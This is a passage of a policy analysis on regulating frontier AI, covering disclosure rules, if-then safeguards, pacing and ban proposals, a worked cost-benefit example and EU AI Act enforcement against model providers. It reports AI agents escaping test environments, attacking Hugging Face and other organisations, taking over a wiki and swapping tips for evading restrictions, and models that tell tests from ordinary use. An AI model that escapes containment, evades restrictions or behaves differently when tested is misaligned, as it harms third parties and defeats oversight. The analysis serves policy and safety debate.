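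An AI agent can also do damage when no criminal is using it. Developers and evaluators were still running the agents that took unauthorised action against real systems in the tests disclosed in July 2026. A defender of use rules could answer that testing is itself a use and should be regulated as one. That is fair, but it would impose duties on developers before they sell anything, which is much of what supporters of model rules want. Such duties also need careful drafting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported even under the EU's model rules unless regulators interpret those rules in light of their purpose.

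### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer within their borders. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that these governments cannot steer AI development in the United States and China and should stop trying. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht, 2026) points to repeated delays in enforcing the AI Act and predicts that a developer facing a burdensome demand would get the US government to resist it. Meanwhile, criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. Leicht wants these countries to focus on defending against misuse and protecting their economies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and industries.

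This is an argument about political power, and it gives the United States and China no reason to avoid regulating models. China's rules so far apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public. The argument is also hard to test, because hardly any jurisdictions have tried regulating models. Among the twenty that Schwab and colleagues studied, none outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

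The EU's influence may depend on the kind of duty it imposes. Schwab and colleagues describe research suggesting that a developer can cheaply write more detailed documents for Europe than for other markets. Changing the model itself for one market costs more, so a developer might apply a European safety measure everywhere. A country with a small market has much less leverage than the EU, so Leicht's advice looks sound for such a country.

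### Evidence that should change minds

The 2023 claim that risk lies in applications and not in the technology now looks much less convincing, because the incidents during testing happened before there was any application in the ordinary sense.

The low 2024 estimate of cyber risk by Kapoor and colleagues should also be revisited, because it explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos Preview has far outdone its predecessor at writing exploits, and OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. These results show what models can do, but they do not show that open models in particular add much risk, because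 that depends on what attackers could already do with closed models and older tools.

Newsom's point about small models has become stronger now that extra computation and better tools can make a small model much more capable after training. This weakens the case for size thresholds but not for testing what a model can do.

Supporters of use rules should move towards model rules if controlled trials show that attackers succeed much more often with a new model than with existing tools, or if attacks start to succeed against organisations that patch promptly and keep good backups. Evidence that a developer's restrictions had stopped real attacks should also count in favour of model rules. If attackers routinely switched to an unrestricted model within weeks, that would be evidence against them.

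Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start on fixing the flaws the model found. If most of the serious ones are still unfixed when the weights of an equally capable model become public, delaying wider access will have achieved little.

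## How much to require before the evidence is in

People who agree that the law should put duties on developers disagree about whether a developer may release a new model before anyone knows if it is dangerous. Some would allow the release if the developer publishes its tests and lets outsiders check them. Others would prohibit it until someone has shown that the model is safe enough.

### Disclosure first

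In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on regulating generative AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify" without endorsing or opposing any bill. Developers would publish more about their data, security and pre-release tests. The law would protect employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test the models. After release, there would be a system for reporting harmful incidents.

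Experts interpret the same evidence very differently. Some think society-wide harm is decades away, and others think it could come within months. The case for starting with rules that produce evidence is that they are useful whichever group is right.

Bommasani and colleagues accept simulations and historical comparisons as evidence and don't insist on waiting for actual harm. They remark that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also warn against relying only on what companies disclose. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying to make the science look unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The "verify" half of the motto therefore calls for independent checks on what companies claim.

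A recent case supports compulsory reporting. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, OpenAI did not disclose that its AI agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and exchanged tips there for evading restrictions. The public learned of it only because researchers later found out.

### Safeguards that switch on when a capability appears

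An "if-then" commitment is a compromise between the camps. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the safeguards it will apply if a model turns out to have that capability. Until then, the developer continues its work as before. Many safety frameworks contain such thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold that Anthropic used in early 2025, when it required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. In February the company warned that its next model might well need them. In May it applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Google sets an early-warning level below its critical level,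 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks.

The same capability threshold can put the burden of proof on the developer or on those who want safeguards, depending on how the rule is worded. If safeguards apply only once someone shows that a model has the capability, a developer with poor tests can carry on without them. If the rule instead requires safeguards until the developer shows that the model lacks the capability, that developer has to apply them.

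Companies wrote most of these commitments themselves and can rewrite them. Xavier proposes that public institutions adopt their own triggers for the AI they use. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, and officials would revisit the arrangements every three or six months. Nobody has yet tested this scheme in practice. Any trigger also depends on tests that detect the capability, and detection is harder when models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

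### Missing evidence as a reason to act

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard favours whoever controls the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some accidents also give little statistical warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded during its tenth launch. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell add that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

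Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it makes process rules more urgent. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting shutdown procedures and reporting incidents.

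Much of this list would fit in the California report. It mainly adds legal pressure, since courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a legal duty, companies have a reason not to write such documents. Lawyers commonly warn clients that they can lose a lawsuit because of an engineer's email about a possible defect, so under voluntary disclosure the developer that looks hardest for dangers takes the greatest legal risk.

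Casper and colleagues argue that process rules impose little burden because leading developers have already promised to do many of the things they require. This is convincing for registration and incident reports, but an outside risk assessment is a heavier burden, particularly if it delays a release.

### Approval, pacing and prohibition

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explains that the company supported transparency laws in 2025 because detailed safety rules might have missed the most important risks. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since persuaded him that the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

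He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would undergo independent tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. In one passage, he says the government could then block the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards, and in another, a model that presents unacceptable risks. A bill would have to choose between these standards, because unclear test results would be enough to block a release under the first but not the second.

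Approval also requires people who can carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework published by OpenAI. It found that the framework gives far more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it would need, most of which do not exist yet. If a law requires approval before competent assessors exist, officials must either approve models they cannot judge or delay every model.

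By September Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work permanently inside each frontier company.
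- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Nolan reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, but still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

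Amodei himself says the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. His warning that a similar group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is a rather specific forecast, but the incident itself is evidence of how agents can behave, and their abilities have kept growing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and should not set the pace. A slower race could protect the leader's position, which is a good reason to have public officials set any limits, though it does not show that limits are unnecessary. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

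Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and on systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, developers of advanced systems would then need federal approval to deploy them. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

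The pause requires proof of safety, and the ban is stricter because no proof would lift it. The first definition, read literally, might cover some models on the market. The summary gives no fixed end date for the pause, so an administration that was slow to set up the agency would prolong it regardless of the evidence.

### Collingridge, precaution and open options

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but people do not yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, changing it is difficult and expensive.

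Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as an example. Its early designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program intended only to count connected machines. It spread to between 5% and 10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. Researchers already knew about the internet's security weaknesses, but many remained when it became a commercial network. Collingridge's dilemma shows that delay had disadvantages regulators could not easily see, but not that they should have acted earlier on any particular weakness.

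The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against potentially catastrophic harm without waiting for scientific certainty. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject it as a guide to AI policy. They argue that strict rules could push development into countries with less oversight and delay useful inventions, and that a principle starting from ignorance about the risks gives little help in choosing what to regulate.

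Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If precaution means avoiding every possible grave harm, it rules out both releasing a powerful medical model and withholding it. A more usable version gives extra weight to irreversible harms, but lawmakers must still compare the risks of releasing a model with the risks of withholding it.

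Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but build the ability to impose them quickly. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, train staff to test models and write definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Since institutions take years to build, a government that waits until it is certain may then be unable to act. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that, without preparation, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

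Winter and Bullock describe the burden on companies as negligible, but their list includes mandatory testing by government, which could be a substantial burden. Their strategy also assumes that governments will use their new powers in time.

### An invented example with two periods

A calculation with invented figures shows why it matters whether lawmakers can undo a rule. A rule on a new model costs society $1 billion per period. The model has a 3% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it would do $100 billion of harm in the first period without the rule, and the rule would prevent half of that harm. By the second period everyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

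On average over the two possibilities, acting at once saves 0.03 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $1.5 billion and costs $1 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. In the second period, the government keeps the rule if the model is dangerous and repeals it if not. A government that had waited would also have the rule only if the model is dangerous, so the second period does not affect the comparison.

Now suppose the government can never repeal the rule. There is a 97% chance that the model is harmless, in which case the country pays another $1 billion for no benefit. This raises the expected extra cost of acting early to 1 + 0.97 = $1.97 billion. That exceeds the $1.5 billion saved, so waiting is better by $0.47 billion.

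Let p be the chance of danger, H the harm, r the share of it that the rule prevents and c the cost per period. Acting now pays if

prH > c, when the government can repeal the rule

prH > c + (1 − p)c, when it cannot

With the figures above, a repealable rule is worth having if the chance of danger is above 2%, and a permanent one only if it is above about 3.9%. Real laws fall between the two, because a legislature might not repeal a useless rule. At a 3% chance of danger, acting early is still worthwhile if the probability that a useless rule survives is below about 52%.

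An expiry clause repeals a rule automatically unless lawmakers renew it. This appeals to people who fear useless rules and may persuade them to accept a rule sooner, which people who fear the model want. But a needed rule could also lapse. If a dangerous model would do as much harm in the second period as in the first, the expected loss from letting the rule lapse is 0.03 × (50 − 1) = $1.47 billion, against $0.97 billion from keeping a useless one. The clause is therefore worth having only if lawmakers fail to renew needed rules less than two-thirds as often as they fail to repeal useless ones. They may well meet that condition when a danger is obvious, but a deadlocked legislature might not.

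So far we have assumed that the government learns the truth without requiring anything of developers. Suppose instead that it learns the truth only if it requires them to disclose their tests and incidents, and that the harm in the second period would again be $100 billion. The last column of the table shows how much better the government could expect to do in the second period if it knew the truth than if it didn't. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

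| Chance that the model is dangerous | Gain from a repealable rule now | Gain from a permanent rule now | Value of learning the truth by period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.50 | −1.49 | 0.49 |
| 3% | +0.50 | −0.47 | 0.97 |
| 10% | +4.00 | +3.10 | 0.90 |

Someone who puts the chance of danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% disagree about the rule, but both should pay for disclosure. Without it, the first would leave the model alone and might miss a danger, while the second would impose a rule that might be unnecessary. Disclosure will rarely settle the matter, but even a one-in-five chance of doing so would be worth about $100 million to the first person and $180 million to the second.

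### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any estimate of it, while according to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In the example, the right decision is different at 2% than at 4%, and no existing method can measure such a risk that precisely.

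If the possible harm were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, a repealable rule would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.02%. Critics of precaution can fairly complain that, with harm that large, almost any guess at the probability would justify almost any rule. But some harm is permanent, and waiting is attractive in the example only because the government can still act in the second period. It could not act after a catastrophe that killed most people or left them unable to control AI systems, so permanent harm deserves at least as much attention as permanent regulation.

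The example also assumes that the evidence arrives whatever the government does. But researchers learn a good deal by building and using models, so a long pause could delay some of the evidence needed to end it. Disclosure can also inform lawmakers too late, because it describes models that already exist. If developers release a much stronger model every few months, lawmakers may learn the truth about one after its successor has replaced it.

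That makes disclosure alone less adequate than it was in 2025 and strengthens the case for lawmakers to pass if-then rules in advance. For the gravest risks, these rules should apply whenever a developer cannot rule out the dangerous ability. If lawmakers start drafting only after the ability appears, they will probably be too late for that model.

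## European Union: the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how people use them, and most of the Act still does. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. It imposes few or no requirements on most other systems.

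General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can be used to reject job applicants or to book meeting rooms. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, national governments proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties specifically for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, but in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter with two tiers of duties. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, would also have to take safety measures.

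The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable for models did not change, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor. The rules for models, which negotiators added late, can therefore already be enforced with penalties, while the high-risk rules at the core of the original proposal do not yet apply.

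### What every provider must document

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that places a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that they apply wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU generally also has to appoint a representative inside it.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires every provider to:

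- write technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
- adopt a copyright policy, which must respect the wishes of rights holders who have refused to let others mine their work for data
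- publish a summary of the training content, using the Commission's template.

The information for downstream companies is meant for businesses like the clinic whose booking assistant runs on someone else's model. The provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the clinic will not learn everything. The provider of an ordinary model must record the results of its evaluations, but Article 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, so the record may contain little.

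Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce either kind of documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's design and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

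The reasoning is presumably that people can examine an open model themselves, which is only partly true. They cannot learn from the weights which tests the developer ran or which faults it knew about. A clinic that builds on a modest open model therefore has a weaker right to that information than a clinic that pays for access to a closed one.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time many of them will be out of use.

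### Added duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk, so notification can come before release. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it once they know they are developing such a model.

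The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer for a very large model and on the Commission for a smaller one.

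Article 55 sets out those heavier duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and sabotage. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

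The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk or require official approval before a model's release. Developers decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough to release a model, and may have to defend that judgment later. These are mostly what Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell call process rules. But the Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model go well beyond process, and a company has to consider them when deciding whether to release a model whose safety is uncertain.

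### What the Code of Practice can prove

Article 55 sets goals but omits most of the methods for meeting them. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies many of those methods. All providers can use its chapters on transparency and copyright, while its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind everyone. A provider can show that it meets them in any of these ways:

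| Route | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Code | The provider can rely on it as evidence of compliance | In use by most leading developers |
| Follow a harmonised standard | The law presumes compliance on every point that the standard covers | No standard yet |
| Use other adequate means | The provider must satisfy the Commission that its measures are good enough | The only route for companies that reject the Code |

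If the Commission doubted that a developer had tested its model thoroughly for hacking abilities, and the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to prove that the developer had nevertheless broken the law. A developer that had followed the Code instead would have good evidence of compliance but no legal presumption of it. The Commission could still find its tests inadequate, although this would be awkward after officials had assessed the Code as adequate.

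The Digital Omnibus confirmed this weaker status. Under the older wording, still shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, still assesses whether a code is adequate, together with a board of national representatives.

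Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for the duties in that chapter. xAI is therefore in the same position as Meta on transparency and copyright.

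A company that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". It might compare its procedures with the Code line by line and explain each difference. For example, a developer that tests for biological risks less often than the Code recommends could argue that it runs a more sensitive test each time. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer has complied. Refusing to sign is legal, but it probably means more work. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

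### From a first question to a fine

If AI agents running on a developer's newest model began breaking into other companies' networks, and the AI Office suspected that the developer had never tested properly for this, the Office would probably begin by talking to the developer. The Commission calls such technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages contain the amended text of those powers.

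**Requests for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

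If the developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The developer must give access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code. In the invented case, the experts could try to reproduce the break-ins and check whether the developer's own tests should have revealed the danger.

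Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined.

The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever that is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Act therefore requires an evaluation before the Commission requests a better filter, but not before it requests the model's withdrawal. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the more drastic step.

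The Commission and the developer can also settle. In the invented case, the developer might offer to restrict the model's hacking abilities to verified security professionals. The Commission could make that promise legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

Nobody can recall published weights, so Article 93 is useful for open models mostly if the Commission acts within the first few days after release.

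**Fines.** The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The list on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also includes failing to answer a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a request for measures. If T is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, the maximum is

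F = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, or 3% of its sales, while one with sales of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15%. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a small provider should not expect the maximum fine for a late document. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

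### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent requests for information to providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, who founded a company that represents providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

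The title "simple request" may be a deliberate sign of restraint. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without risking a fine, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act obliges providers to answer any request, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission could send another request before fining a company that did not answer.

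Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Most had to answer questions about copyright. A year after the duty to publish a summary began to apply, many developers had published only a sketchy one or none at all.

A smaller group, which included some developers of the most advanced models, had to answer questions about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies or say how many there were. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some of the most advanced developers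 received no letter because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's next letters concerned specific incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

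In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about these events. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

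On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission would not confirm this. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceeding against either company.

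If it does open one, the companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both report doubts about whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

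The Commission has some arguments in its favor. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it would be less help to a developer running further tests on a model it already sold. Stan describes Sol, one of the OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. Even so, the Commission would have to prove negligence or intent before it could fine anyone, and nobody has tested any of these arguments in court.

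### A separate procedure for AI systems

On 12 October the Commission also published a draft regulation on how it will conduct certain cases, but the draft does not apply to the model rules. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that it covers two groups of AI systems that the Digital Omnibus placed under the Commission's exclusive supervision: systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT belongs to the first group because OpenAI also makes its underlying model.

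The draft implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see sensitive parts of the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

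The Commission has stronger powers over these systems than over models. In cases about systems, the Omnibus lets it inspect a company's premises and impose recurring penalties. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, do not provide for inspections. If a chatbot causes harm, investigators may therefore prefer to treat the case as one about the system, even when the cause lies in the model. This is of little use when an unreleased model causes the harm, because there may be no product to investigate.

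### Who does the work

Shortly before the powers took effect, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that would evaluate frontier models. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the AI Office. The compliance team has about one person for each company that received the copyright questions in August.

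The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. It has opened channels for whistleblowers and downstream companies that suspect a model provider of breaking the rules. These channels are inexpensive but could be important, since a developer's employees and customers may notice a problem long before a regulator does.

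The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's budget for 2027. A report by Pour Demain, a group that favours strong enforcement, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That figure depends on how many developers and models the Office has to watch closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which also favours strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would reduce the need for new staff, but leave the Office little time for the 30 or so companies that have not explained their training data.

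### Critics who want more

Shortly before the Commission could begin fining model providers, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing of the first known intrusion of its kind by an AI agent "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Benifei argued more broadly that the AI Office should use its powers more actively, which it began to do within the month.

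A more basic objection is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter making this point, signed by The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and the removal of models from the market.

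Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, but when the aim is to check compliance, it may do so only after finding the provider's information insufficient. Officials therefore have to notice that something is missing or wrong in a developer's account before they can test the model. When the concern is a systemic risk, an alert from the Scientific Panel can let the Commission evaluate the model without first making that finding, though the panel also needs information to raise an alert.

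The fines can also be criticized as too small. For any large company, the maximum is 3% of a year's sales, or about eleven days' worth. A developer might accept the fine as a cost of business if it expected to earn more than that from a month's lead over its competitors, particularly if it thought a fine unlikely. Christoph notes that the upper limits are 4% under the EU's data protection law and 6% under its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act.

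Withdrawal is the greater threat to such a company. If a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the sales it would lose in 55 days out of that market would equal the largest possible fine. But the threat deters developers only if they believe the Commission would carry it out, which would cut off many thousands of European businesses that rely on the model. The Commission might be more willing to restrict a single dangerous feature.

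### Critics who want less

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) because it believed that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main obligations by two years. The complaint about scope deserves an answer, because companies had reason to fear that a voluntary code would become compulsory in practice. The Omnibus has since made this less likely by removing the power to give a code general validity. Meta can also comply by other means, but it must explain them in more detail.

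The complaint about cost is less convincing for models than for high-risk uses. Lawmakers conceded in the Omnibus that the Act was more burdensome than they had expected, but they attributed this to missing standards and unfinished national arrangements for high-risk systems, and did not change the rules for models. Mistral's chief executive signed the companies' letter asking for a delay, but Mistral then signed the Code, which suggests that the company could accept it. In 2023, The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost well under 1% of the investment in a very large model, even under stricter rules than those the EU adopted.

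Smaller providers have a better case that the rules are burdensome. A company that trains a modest closed model must write both sets of documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary, and the maximum fine for serious failures is at least €15 million. The open-source exemption helps only companies willing to give their weights away. A simpler template for small providers would reduce the burden without weakening the rules on the most capable models.

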